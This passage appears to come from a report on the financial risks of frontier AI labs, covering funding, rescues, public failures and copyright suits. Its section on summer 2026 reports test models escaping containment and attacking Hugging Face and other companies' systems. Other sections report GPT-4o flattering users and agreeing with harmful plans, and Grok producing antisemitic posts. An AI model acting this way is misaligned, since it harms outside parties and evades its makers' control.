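### Labs whose parents can pay

Google DeepMind, Meta's AI division and xAI could draw on their parent companies' money in such a test. In the scenario where revenue falls by 30%, Anthropic's first-year shortfall would be $48 billion. Alphabet made a net profit of about $132 billion in 2025, so it could have covered that shortfall almost three times over. Meta made about $60 billion and could have covered it once. According to CBS News, SpaceX raised $75 billion from its share sale in June 2026, enough to cover a shortfall at the same rate for about 19 months.

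The parent companies have other uses for their money, though. Both Alphabet and Meta spend heavily on data centres, and Alphabet's plan to raise $80 billion for AI suggests that even its profits don't comfortably cover everything it wants to build. Whether a parent keeps funding a lab also depends on who controls the parent. Meta kept funding its virtual-reality division through years of losses, including an operating loss of about $19 billion in 2025. Mark Zuckerberg could ignore shareholders who objected because he holds a majority of the votes. A less committed owner might have closed the division, and a parent could likewise close an AI lab that fell behind.

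Anthropic's founders have similar protection from impatient shareholders because they control just over half of the votes on most matters. But if Anthropic could not pay its lenders and suppliers, they would have a strong say in what happened next, whatever the founders or the trust preferred.

The distinction between stand-alone and parent-owned labs is also imperfect, because Anthropic, a stand-alone lab, buys computing from two of the parent companies. Alphabet expects at least $121.3 billion from Anthropic and also owns shares in it. If Anthropic collapsed, Gemini and Grok would have one less competitor, but their owners would lose a very large customer.

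### Money that goes round in a circle

Several of Anthropic's suppliers are also its investors or lenders, which critics call circular financing. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in a lab and the lab spends the money on that company's computers, the cloud company gets the $10 billion back as revenue and still owns the shares. It may also report a gain on those shares. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon booked a gain of $16.8 billion on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026.

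This circular financing is not a problem if customers eventually pay for what the computers produce. It is most dangerous when investors' money pays for most of the computing, because the apparent demand then disappears as soon as they stop investing. Anthropic was in roughly that position in early 2025, when its computing cost twice its revenue. By the first half of 2026, its revenue covered the whole computing bill, which weakened the charge of circularity. But future bills are much larger, and customers haven't yet shown that they will pay enough to cover them.

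A lab that lost customers might lose such financing at the same time. According to Rijo's account of the contracts, Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, and some of Amazon's depends on milestones. The stress test may be too mild if Anthropic was counting on that money to pay for future computing.

Outsiders would find it hard to trace who loses money if a frontier lab comes under financial strain. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a deal in which the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were reportedly arranging about $36 billion of debt for a separate company that would buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. The aim was to keep the debt off Anthropic's balance sheet. Broadcom would protect the lenders holding the safest debt against some of the loss if the chips fell in value. If Anthropic stopped paying rent, the loss might fall partly on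 Broadcom and partly on lenders who had never dealt with Anthropic directly.

*Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and counts 18 relationships, only four of which appear by name on both sides. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, which runs a large computing network. Akamai disclosed the relationship, but Anthropic's prospectus doesn't mention Akamai. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes also differ by $15.7 billion. An investor could therefore read all the filings and still not know who would lose how much. These discrepancies aren't evidence of wrongdoing, since companies can have legitimate reasons for valuing things differently or leaving out a smaller supplier.

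The Bank of England had similar worries about the whole industry. Its December 2025 *Financial Stability Report* warned that AI companies were relying more on debt to build infrastructure, and that their growing links with lenders and each other could spread losses if share prices fell sharply. By then, the large cloud companies had begun to sell bonds on a large scale. The Bank was writing about the financial system and did not predict that any particular lab would fail. Its warning matters to the labs because the companies most likely to rescue them could run short of money at the same time as the labs.

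*Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (Scripps News, 2026) reported that investors bought a record amount of stock despite worries about an AI bubble. Anthropic keeps that money even if its share price later falls, but a fall would make it harder to raise more and would reduce the value of employees' shares.

### Who might rescue a lab

Anthropic's suppliers would have good reasons to keep it in business. Suppose a lab has promised a cloud company $100 billion and can't pay in full, and the cloud company could rent the same machines to others for $60 billion. The cloud company should then accept any offer above $60 billion, a discount of up to 40%, because it would get less if the lab closed. It may also agree to wait longer for its money or take shares instead of cash. Broadcom's notes show that one supplier has already agreed to something like this in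 advance.

A lab can count on its suppliers least after a failure that is its own fault. If a scandal hurts one lab while demand for AI stays strong, the supplier can rent the machines to a competitor at nearly the full price and has little reason to offer a discount. If demand collapses everywhere, the machines may be worth only $20 billion to anyone else, and the supplier should accept a price cut of up to 80%. But its other customers will be asking for discounts too, and it may not be able to afford them all.

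An outright purchase would be harder. Few companies could buy a lab valued at hundreds of billions of dollars, even if its value fell steeply, and the most likely buyers already compete with it or supply it, so competition authorities might object. Amazon's agreement with Anthropic caps its stake at 12%, which would limit how many shares it could accept in place of unpaid bills unless the two renegotiated. A sale might still save the models and much of the staff, but the new owner would decide how cautiously to release the models.

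Governments might also help. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested the federal government could provide a "backstop" for loans to buy chips, meaning that taxpayers would cover some of the lenders' losses. The reaction was hostile, and Friar soon said OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. Altman added that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions. David Sacks, who then advised the White House on AI, ruled out a federal bailout and said that if one of the country's leading labs failed, others would take its place.

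Sacks's argument holds as long as only one lab is in trouble. During the 2008 financial crisis, the American government rescued companies such as the insurer AIG mainly because their failure would have brought down others. If several labs stopped paying at once, the losses would spread to cloud companies and to whoever had bought their bonds, and officials might change their minds. In August 2025, the government also showed it would invest in a technology company it considered strategic by taking a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel.

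Another reason to intervene, even if nobody would miss the lab commercially, is that a bankrupt lab's models still have to be protected from theft and monitored for misuse. Creditors trying to recover their money may want to cut security and safety staff. A government could pay for this work, or limit who may buy the models, without rescuing the shareholders.

Labs can't count on a government rescue, and Anthropic has less reason than most to expect help from Washington after its dispute with the Pentagon. If a lab expected a rescue anyway, the effect on its caution would depend on the terms. A bailout that preserved the owners' shares would leave them with less to lose and make rushing more attractive. Owners and managers would still have nearly as much to lose as before if the bailout wiped out the owners and replaced the managers.

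## Whether public failures cost a lab more than falling behind

Between 2023 and 2026, each of the five best-known labs suffered at least one public embarrassment, and several also fell behind a competitor. As far as outsiders can tell, no embarrassment cost a lab close to the 30% of revenue in the stress test. Falling behind did more visible damage. The two effects are hard to separate, though, because a public mistake can also make investors think a lab is behind.

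### Chatbot scandals

Google announced its chatbot Bard on February 6, 2023, about ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In an advertisement, Bard claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. A telescope in Chile had done so in 2004. On February 8, after journalists noticed the mistake, Alphabet's shares fell nearly 8%, reducing its market value by about $100 billion.

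*When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026), a survey of AI incidents and responses, lists a $100 billion fall in Alphabet's market value among the costs of these incidents. But it adds that the fall closely coincided with criticism of the company's technical readiness in AI. Microsoft had presented a version of Bing built on OpenAI's technology on February 7, and Google's own presentation the next day disappointed many viewers. An error about a telescope can hardly have reduced Google's future profits by $100 billion. More plausibly, investors took it as a sign that Google was behind in a technology that threatened its search business. If so, most of this loss, the best known from an AI failure, came from falling behind.

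By the middle of May 2023, the shares had recovered to above their price before the mistake. Google improved the chatbot and renamed it Gemini a year after the announcement. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reports that Google was taking consumers from OpenAI by June 2026.

OpenAI's best-known product failure had even less effect on its business. On April 25, 2025, it finished updating GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, even when they described harmful plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company said it had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI could have avoided this error. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users in a trial seemed to like it.

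ChatGPT nevertheless grew from about 500 million weekly users at the end of March to about 800 million in October. Over roughly the same period, investors raised their valuation of OpenAI from $300 billion to $500 billion. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August, so many people complained that it soon brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. Users evidently liked GPT-4o even without the withdrawn update, and a lab can't rely on customers to punish a fault that many of them enjoy.

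On July 8, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic messages on X, Elon Musk's social network. xAI apologised and blamed a code change that had been active for 16 hours. Six days after the posts, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. In January 2026, users had Grok make sexualised images of real people, including children. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked it for up to three weeks, and several other governments opened investigations. xAI announced that month that it had raised $20 billion, although investors had probably committed much of the money before the scandal peaked. In February, SpaceX bought xAI at a valuation of $250 billion.

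By October 2026, 6.3% of American businesses using the payments company Ramp were paying xAI, now called SpaceXAI. That share had risen 2.2 percentage points in a month, Ramp's economist Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*. He calls SpaceXAI the fastest-growing software company in Ramp's data and expects it to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic for business customers. The scandals clearly didn't drive Grok out of the market. They may have delayed its adoption by businesses, but a late start and weaker products could also explain why SpaceXAI's share was still about a seventh of Anthropic's.

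### Models that entered outside systems during tests

The incidents of summer 2026 were more serious because the models acted outside their makers' control and did things nobody had asked them to do. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that models it was testing for cybersecurity skills had escaped from the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. The breach's immediate consequences were limited, but Booth points out that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

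Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models entered real outside systems during tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error connected them to the internet. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered other companies' systems. These were all unforced errors to some degree, since a lab can isolate a test properly before it starts.

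If business customers had been alarmed, some should have stopped paying. The table shows the share of Ramp's customers that paid each of the two stand-alone labs. The figures come from Kitson's *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (2026), SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) and Kharazian. The August values are calculated from the changes reported for September.

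| Month in 2026 | Paid Anthropic | Paid OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| May | 41% | 39% |
| July | almost 44% | about 40% |
| August | 43.6% | 39.5% |
| September | 43.8% | 40.6% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% |

OpenAI's share may have slipped by half a percentage point in August, just after its disclosure, but the July figure is rounded too coarsely to confirm this. OpenAI's share then rose by more than a point in September. Anthropic's share barely moved while it was disclosing its incidents and rose afterwards. Ramp's sample covers more than 70,000 American businesses, but it overrepresents technology companies and misses many large corporations, which may be more cautious.

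OpenAI's revenue also rose, reaching $10 billion in the third quarter, nearly 50% more than in the second and almost three times the figure a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). By November the company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, up from $852 billion before the breach. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the rebound to demand for its newer models and business products. OpenAI had also cut its prices aggressively, and Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, quotes a judgement that the company was still "far off from profitability".

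These figures rule out a mass departure, but a smaller loss could easily go unnoticed. If the breach had cost OpenAI 5% of its third-quarter sales, revenue would otherwise have grown by about 58% instead of 50%. Nobody forecast OpenAI's growth accurately enough to notice such a difference. Even OpenAI's own figures were unreliable. In late September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion and that sales to businesses had more than doubled since July. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI told investors that the true rate was $20 billion lower than it had indicated, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026). The correction was embarrassing for a company seeking investment, but it evidently didn't stop the fundraising.

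Customers may have stayed because the incidents harmed other companies and did not disrupt the customers' own work with ChatGPT or Claude. Customers who wanted to punish one lab would also have struggled to find a competitor without a similar incident. Large labs may therefore avoid losing customers to one another when they all make the same kind of mistake.

Rolfes, the PitchBook analyst, told Morningstar that rogue models were a real investment risk that would grow as the models gained more autonomy and access to real systems. He expected labs to face legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security spending, slower deployment or damage to customers' trust. In 2026, security spending and slower deployment were the easiest of these to see, since OpenAI paused some work and added expensive monitoring. A failure can therefore harm a lab mainly through the lab's own response, even when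 its customers don't react.

### The move from ChatGPT to Claude

Consumers did react to OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon in February 2026, which followed Anthropic's refusal to allow every lawful use of its models. Their reaction is the best-measured case of people leaving one lab for another on principle, although OpenAI chose to make the deal, so it wasn't a failure in the same sense as an escaped model.

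Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, used estimates from Sensor Tower, which tracks apps. Four times as many Americans uninstalled ChatGPT on Saturday, February 28, as on the day before, and one-star reviews rose almost ninefold. American downloads of Claude grew by 37% on the Friday and another 51% on the Saturday, and its revenue from in-app subscriptions rose by 28% and then 25%. Claude, which had ranked 124th in Apple's American app store a month earlier, took first place from ChatGPT. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* that OpenAI may have helped its biggest competitor win first place.

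These percentages compare one day with the next, so they can make a small change look large. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by 13% on the Saturday, but many people use it for work and fewer do so at weekends. Compared with a week earlier, the fall was only about 2%. Worldwide, daily users rose on the following Monday.

The same movement could still matter a great deal to Anthropic. ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times as large as Claude's, so 2% of it was more people than Claude's entire mobile audience. A boycott therefore helps a small competitor much more than it hurts a large lab. Still, even a small lasting loss of revenue would have made the deal unprofitable for OpenAI. The company was earning about $2 billion a month that spring, so losing 1% of its revenue for a year would have cost it about $240 million, more than the Pentagon contract's maximum value of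 $200 million.

There is little sign that the boycott did lasting damage. Lee's figures stop in early March. In June, ChatGPT's share of the chatbot market fell below 50% for the first time, but Hale reports that it still had over a billion monthly users and that consumers were increasingly choosing Gemini. Google had played no part in the contract dispute, so product preference explains the shift better than protest does. Anthropic kept its lead among Ramp's businesses into October, but those customers buy AI mostly for programming and had reasons unrelated to the Pentagon to prefer Claude.

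### What falling behind cost Meta and smaller labs

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, and many developers found them disappointing. They also learned that Meta had entered a specially tuned version in a popular chatbot ranking instead of the one it released to the public. Meta repeatedly delayed the largest model in the series. In June it agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI division. Meta also offered some researchers pay packages reportedly worth more than $100 million.

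Meta's advertising business protected it from the usual consequences of a weak product. The company's revenue grew by 22% in 2025, because advertisers pay to reach people on Facebook and Instagram whether or not Llama is any good. Investors were less tolerant of what Meta was spending to catch up. On October 30, 2025, a day after Meta said its AI spending would grow much faster in 2026, its shares fell by 11%. The fall erased about $200 billion of market value, twice as much as Alphabet lost after the Bard error. Meta's results also included a large one-off tax charge, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to the spending plans. But Alphabet raised its own spending plans on the same evening as Meta and its shares rose, so investors apparently objected less to expensive data centres when the company building them had successful models.

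A year and a half after Llama 4, Meta was still competing. It had released the new division's first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, this time without publishing the weights. Yet Kharazian expects OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI to compete for business customers, without Meta. Meta could afford to keep its lab running and fund a second attempt, but it could not quickly regain its position.

Smaller labs had no such protection. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 to build a rival to ChatGPT. Nine months later, Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff, reportedly paying the company about $650 million, largely to license its models. In June 2024, Amazon hired the founders and many of the employees of Adept, a lab that built AI agents. No scandal preceded either event. Both labs still had good reputations, but they stopped competing because they lacked the money and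 customers to keep up with larger companies. Inflection's last model before the deal performed quite well, and the company's main difficulty was earning money from it, so technical weakness was probably not the whole cause.

### Anthropic's slow quarter

Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 shows how a milder loss of technical ground affects revenue. Revenue grew by 47%, after 144% in the quarter before. In dollars, it rose by $5.40 billion, $1.44 billion less than the previous increase. Most of the growth came early. SaaStr calculates that sales grew by only 3 to 4% a month in August and September, and Blodget (2026) concluded in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)* that the company had barely grown between July and September.

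Price cuts explain part of this. Nolan reports that lower prices for new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, roughly two-fifths of the $1.44 billion. Customers paid about 40% less per task with one new model, Claude Opus 5.5. The actual effect of the cuts was probably smaller than $600 million, because some customers use a model more when it is cheaper.

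Seasonal effects are another possible explanation. SaaStr notes that AI use fell by about 20% for two weeks around Christmas, equal to about 3% of a quarter's sales, and argues that an August holiday lull would have to be about two and a half times as large to explain the whole gap. That is a good argument against summer as the only cause, though a lull as large as the one at Christmas would still have cost Anthropic about $500 million, nearly as much as the price cuts did. But OpenAI's growth sped up in the same summer, so something must also have changed in the two companies' relative positions.

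The most likely difference is customers' opinion of the models, one of the causes Mowshowitz suggested. He said people had disliked three successive versions of Anthropic's Opus model. Kharazian told reporters in August that OpenAI's latest products appealed strongly to developers, and that Anthropic's Fable suffered from its high price and its rules on data storage. Anthropic had told users that it would keep their data for 30 days as a measure against misuse. By this account, that measure did more to put off customers than the discovery that Anthropic's models had broken into other companies' systems.

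A small group of heavy users makes these effects larger. The top 1% of Ramp's businesses account for about 80% of its customers' spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. In September, the typical company in this group spent $9,568 per employee on AI, while the median business spent about $16. The heavy spenders cut back by 13% in August and had not fully returned to July's level by September. A lab's exposure therefore depends heavily on a few hundred companies, many of them in technology. If those companies decided that a lab was unsafe to use, it would lose far more than it would from a consumer boycott, but so far they have responded mainly to price and quality.

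The slow quarter did limited harm. Even at its reduced rate, Anthropic grew almost as fast as OpenAI and added more dollars of revenue. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic's implied value in prediction markets fell by about 4% on the news, which would be about $60 billion for a company worth $1.5 trillion. Five weeks later, Anthropic completed its record share sale. The weakness continued into October, when spending by Ramp's customers rose from September by 0.5% on Anthropic's models and 2.1% on OpenAI's. In the week ending October 23, Anthropic still received 60.5% of these businesses' spending on tokens.

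Other companies suffered more. On October 14, the day that Anthropic gave investors its quarterly figures, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing for AI, fell by 15.5%. Shares in its competitor Nebius fell by 10.1% and those in Oracle by 8.8% (吕, 2026, *Anthropic营收增速下滑，AI股遭抛售*). Anthropic's slowdown was not the only cause, since American inflation was also higher than expected that day, which raised fears about interest rates. But the falls show how a lab's slower growth can hurt the suppliers it depends on.

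### What studies of share prices can measure

Economists use event studies to separate the effect of a piece of news from ordinary market movements. They first estimate how a company's shares usually move with the market. If *M* is the market's return on the day of the news and *R* is the company's, the abnormal return is

*R* − (*a* + *b* × *M*),

where *a* and *b* come from the period before the news. Adding up the abnormal returns over several days gives the cumulative abnormal return.

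On the day of the Bard error, Alphabet's shares fell by about 7.7% and the Nasdaq fell by about 1.7%. If Alphabet normally moved one for one with the index (*a* = 0 and *b* = 1), its abnormal return was −6%, a loss of about $80 billion in market value. This method removes the market-wide fall, but it cannot separate the effect of the error from the effects of Microsoft's announcement the day before and Google's disappointing presentation.

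*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) applied the method to incidents at five American financial companies. It found an average short-term cumulative abnormal return of −21.04%, and a three-day loss of 0.13% for the industry as a whole. An average of five can depend on a single company. If four of them had lost 5% each, a fall of about 85% at the fifth would have produced the same result. The companies with incidents also had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow than others, but companies already in financial trouble may be more likely to have incidents. A bank that uses AI badly is also in a different position from a lab that sells it, because the bank's customers can easily switch to a bank that had no incident.

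The nearest evidence on falling behind concerns how technical progress affects other companies. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) measures how closely companies' weekly returns follow the use of AI, with data from January 2024 to April 2026. It compares the most and least sensitive companies around major model releases, and treats releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI separately. The most sensitive companies earned higher returns overall, and their advantage was larger around releases, though an important part of it built up at other times. Investors evidently treat a new frontier model as news about profits. The study doesn't measure what happens to a lab whose own model disappoints.

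Nobody could have run a proper event study on most of the cases above. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when they disclosed their incidents, and a model is too small a part of Alphabet or Meta for an ordinary scandal to stand out from daily noise in the share price. Even in larger samples, falls in share prices after cyberattacks can look highly significant under the usual formulas but not after researchers correct for biases in the method.

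### Why one accident ended Cruise

Cruise, a self-driving taxi company controlled by General Motors, shows that a single failure can end an AI company. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

Cruise's staff met regulators the next day and tried to show them a video of the whole accident, but did not tell them about the dragging. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate later blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof that anyone had meant to deceive. California suspended Cruise's permits on October 24, saying that the vehicles were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country two days later. Its chief executive resigned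 in November, and in December it laid off about a quarter of its staff.

Cruise paid only about $2.1 million in fines to federal and Californian authorities, including $500,000 after it admitted submitting a false report about the accident. The delay was far more expensive. While Cruise slowly resumed testing with human drivers, its competitor Waymo reached more than 150,000 paid trips a week. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the taxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion since 2016, citing the time and money needed to expand and the increasing competition. The accident and the incomplete disclosure had made Cruise fall behind, which persuaded its owner to give up.

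Cruise was unusually fragile because it could not operate without a permit, and California could withdraw that permit in a day. Labs in 2026 mostly need no licence to sell a chatbot, so a scandal doesn't automatically interrupt their sales. Cruise also had very little revenue, so General Motors could save over $1 billion a year by closing it and give up almost nothing. An owner that closed Anthropic or OpenAI would lose billions of dollars in sales every month. A lab that earns little and depends on one impatient parent company would be closer to Cruise's position.

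The injury probably mattered less than the loss of trust. Regulators who depend on a company for information about its product can't safely let it continue once they stop believing it. A frontier lab could make the same mistake after an incident during testing, since outsiders often know only what the lab tells them. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach five days after Hugging Face announced the attack. If OpenAI had kept quiet and an investigator had later traced the attack to its models, governments might have treated the company much more harshly.

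### Limits of a small sample

The cases above include eight public failures by frontier labs: the Bard error, the flattering update, two Grok scandals and the test incidents at four companies. The labs survived all of them. But if each failure had a 30% chance of ending a lab's independence or its place at the frontier, and the outcomes were independent, the labs would still survive all eight about 6% of the time. Their survival therefore can't show that the danger is small. The evidence is even weaker than this calculation implies, because it treats the outcomes as independent, while the four test incidents were similar and happened close together.

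Looking only at today's leading labs also biases the comparison, because it leaves out any lab that a scandal or a weak model ruined early on. Including Inflection and Adept partly corrects for this, but only for labs that fell behind. A scandal may have ruined some small companies before they became well known, and leaving them out would make public failures look less harmful than they are.

The failures were also fairly mild. Nobody has reported a death from any of the test incidents, and the stolen or damaged data belonged to companies that could recover. Cruise lost its permits after an accident that injured one person. If a model shut down a hospital, the reaction would probably be closer to what Cruise faced than to the brief anger over Bard.

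## Whether lawsuits could ruin a lab

Customers forgave most of the labs' public failures, but a court can order even a popular company to pay more than it has. In 2025 Anthropic warned two courts that this might happen to it in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the clearest example so far of a lawsuit that a frontier lab might not have survived. The case concerned how Anthropic had obtained books, not how Claude behaved.

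### The pirated library

The writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024. The company had bought and scanned printed books, but it had also downloaded millions of copies from pirate websites such as Library Genesis. Its defense was fair use, an American rule that sometimes lets people copy copyrighted work without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on the market for it.

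Judge William Alsup treated training and storage as separate uses in his *Order on Fair Use* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). He ruled that training was fair use because it turned the books into something quite different. Scanning purchased books was also fair use, but building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that a company's later purchase of a copy "will not absolve it of liability for the theft", though the purchase might affect the damages.

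The ruling favoured the industry's basic method but left Anthropic facing a trial over the downloads. According to Fortune, the company acknowledged using pirate sites to save time and money. At an assumed $20 a copy, the books that ended up in the case would have cost less than $10 million. The mistake was avoidable, and a lab without competitors would have had less reason to save time.

On July 17, 2025, Alsup certified a class, which allowed the authors to sue on behalf of everyone whose books Anthropic had taken from two pirate libraries. Authors Alliance (2025), which supported Anthropic's request to appeal, objected that the class covered the rights to some 7 million books and put the company under heavy pressure to settle. The final list had only 482,460 works, because it excluded duplicates and any book that lacked a standard identification number or that its owner had not registered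 with the US Copyright Office in time.

### What Anthropic might have owed

American copyright owners can often ask for statutory damages, which don't require them to prove what they lost. The court or jury chooses an amount per work, normally between $750 and $30,000, or up to $150,000 if the defendant broke the law wilfully. For a round 500,000 works, the total could be anywhere from $375 million to $75 billion. The table uses the actual list and, for comparison, the 7 million books that Authors Alliance mentioned.

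| Damages per work | 482,460 works | 7 million works |
|---|---|---|
| $750 (normal minimum) | $362 million | $5.25 billion |
| $3,000 (roughly the settlement) | $1.4 billion | $21 billion |
| $30,000 (maximum if not wilful) | $14.5 billion | $210 billion |
| $150,000 (maximum if wilful) | $72.4 billion | $1,050 billion |

Investors had valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, and the highest possible award for the shorter list would have exceeded that. In early September, Anthropic announced it had raised another $13 billion. An average award of about $27,000 a work would have used up all of the new money, and a jury could have awarded that much without finding that the company acted wilfully.

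An appeal might not have saved Anthropic. A defendant that loses a trial normally has to post a bond for roughly the amount of the judgment, or the winner can start collecting while the appeal continues. Law360 reported that Anthropic told the appeals court it might owe hundreds of billions of dollars, was operating at a loss, and might be unable to post a bond. Texaco, a much larger company, faced the same problem. In 1985 a Texas jury ordered the oil company to pay its competitor Pennzoil $10.5 billion. Texaco could not post a bond that large, and it filed for bankruptcy in 1987 when the courts would no longer protect it from the requirement. It then settled for $3 billion and stayed in business.

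In its *Motion for Stay* (2025), Anthropic asked Alsup to halt the case because the trial was due to begin on December 1, possibly before the appeals court had decided whether to hear an appeal. The company described the damages as potentially "business-threatening" and itself as the smallest of the companies facing such suits. It also called the certification a "death-knell", a legal term for an order that may force a company to settle even if its case is strong. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Seeks Appeal of Authors' Class in AI Training Dispute* (2025) quotes a similar complaint to the appeals court about "inordinate pressure on Anthropic to settle notwithstanding the merits".

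Anthropic had a reason to exaggerate, because both requests were more likely to succeed if the harm looked severe. A total in the hundreds of billions would also have required far more works than the final list contained. But the company acted as if the danger was real. It agreed to settle in August, within six weeks of the certification, while the appeals court was still considering its request.

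### How a settlement removed the danger

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion in instalments, about $3,000 a work before legal fees. A second judge approved the deal in July 2026 (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). By mid-April that year, copyright owners had claimed 91.3% of the listed works, and owners of only 1,802 works had validly opted out. The deal covers Anthropic's past copying of those books. Authors can still sue over Claude's outputs and over anything the company did on or after August 25, 2025.

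An invented example shows why a lab might accept such a price. Suppose Anthropic had a 20% chance of winning at trial, a 56% chance of paying the minimum of $362 million, a 20% chance of paying $10,000 a work, and a 4% chance of paying $50,000 a work. Its average loss at trial would be about $2.1 billion, so settling for $1.5 billion is a good deal, even though it would pay less at trial 76% of the time. The settlement is worthwhile because it removes the 4% chance of a $24 billion award, which the company could not have paid.

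The authors had reasons to settle too. A defendant with $13 billion can pay no more than that on a $72 billion judgment, and would probably pay much less after a bankruptcy. The judge who approved the settlement also noted that the class might have lost at trial and received nothing.

The settlement now looks small because Anthropic has grown. In August 2025 its revenue was running at about $5 billion a year, so the settlement equalled more than three months of sales. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in that much revenue in about eight days. Even the $72.4 billion maximum would be only about a third of the roughly $210 billion it had after its share sale. A young lab may be able to afford a claim that could have ruined it a year earlier, so it has a strong reason to delay the case, while the plaintiff has a strong reason to move quickly.

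### Other copyright cases

The largest pending case is *The New York Times v. OpenAI*, which the newspaper filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. A New York court now handles it together with similar suits. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that the news publishers claim rights to 10.8 million works and want damages for each one. The total would be between $8.1 billion, which is less than OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and $1.62 trillion, which is more than investors thought the company was worth.

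Statutory damages depend heavily on how many works the court counts. Copyright law treats the parts of a compilation as one work for this purpose, though judges differ on when that rule applies. If a judge grouped the articles into newspaper issues of 100 each, OpenAI could afford to lose, because the minimum would fall to $81 million and the maximum to $16.2 billion.

On September 4, 2026, OpenAI and the publishers suing it both asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide central questions without a trial. PPC Land noted that their accounts overlapped little. OpenAI counted 24 word-for-word reproductions in 20 million chat logs, while the publishers counted 10.8 million articles that OpenAI had taken. Both counts can be right, because the publishers measured what went into the models and OpenAI measured what came out. The Trump administration sided with OpenAI, according to The New Indian Express'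 *US government sides with OpenAI in New York Times copyright lawsuit* (2026). The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supported neither side. It argued that training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers probably was not. Stein had not ruled by early November.

The *Times* also asked the court to order the destruction of models trained on its articles. Such an order may be a greater danger than paying damages, because it could stop OpenAI's sales as abruptly as California stopped Cruise's taxis. A judge would probably hesitate to shut down a service with over a billion users, and could instead make OpenAI pay to keep using the articles.

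The music publishers' claims against Anthropic are much smaller. Universal, Concord and others sued in 2023 over the lyrics of about 500 songs, and a judge dismissed some of their claims in March 2025 (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Stein dismisses some, but not all claims v. OpenAI and Microsoft*, 2025). The publishers filed a second suit in January 2026 over more than 20,000 songs. At $150,000 per song, damages for 20,000 songs would be $3 billion, which is twice the authors' settlement but about 1% of Anthropic's cash.

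Labs have also won cases. Two days after Alsup's ruling, another judge in the same court decided that Meta's training on the books of 13 authors was fair use, mainly because the authors had not shown that it harmed their sales. He added that better evidence might change the result in other cases. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reports that in September 2026 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit by programmers who alleged that OpenAI and Microsoft had taken their public code. The programmers had not made it clear enough that they objected to training on their code, so the decision does little to settle whether it is lawful.

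### Claims that chatbots harmed their users

Suits over injured users bear more directly on release decisions than copyright suits do, because they challenge the design and testing of the product rather than how the lab gathers data. The best known is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued in August. According to MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety*, they accuse OpenAI of defective design, failure to warn, wrongful death and unfair competition.

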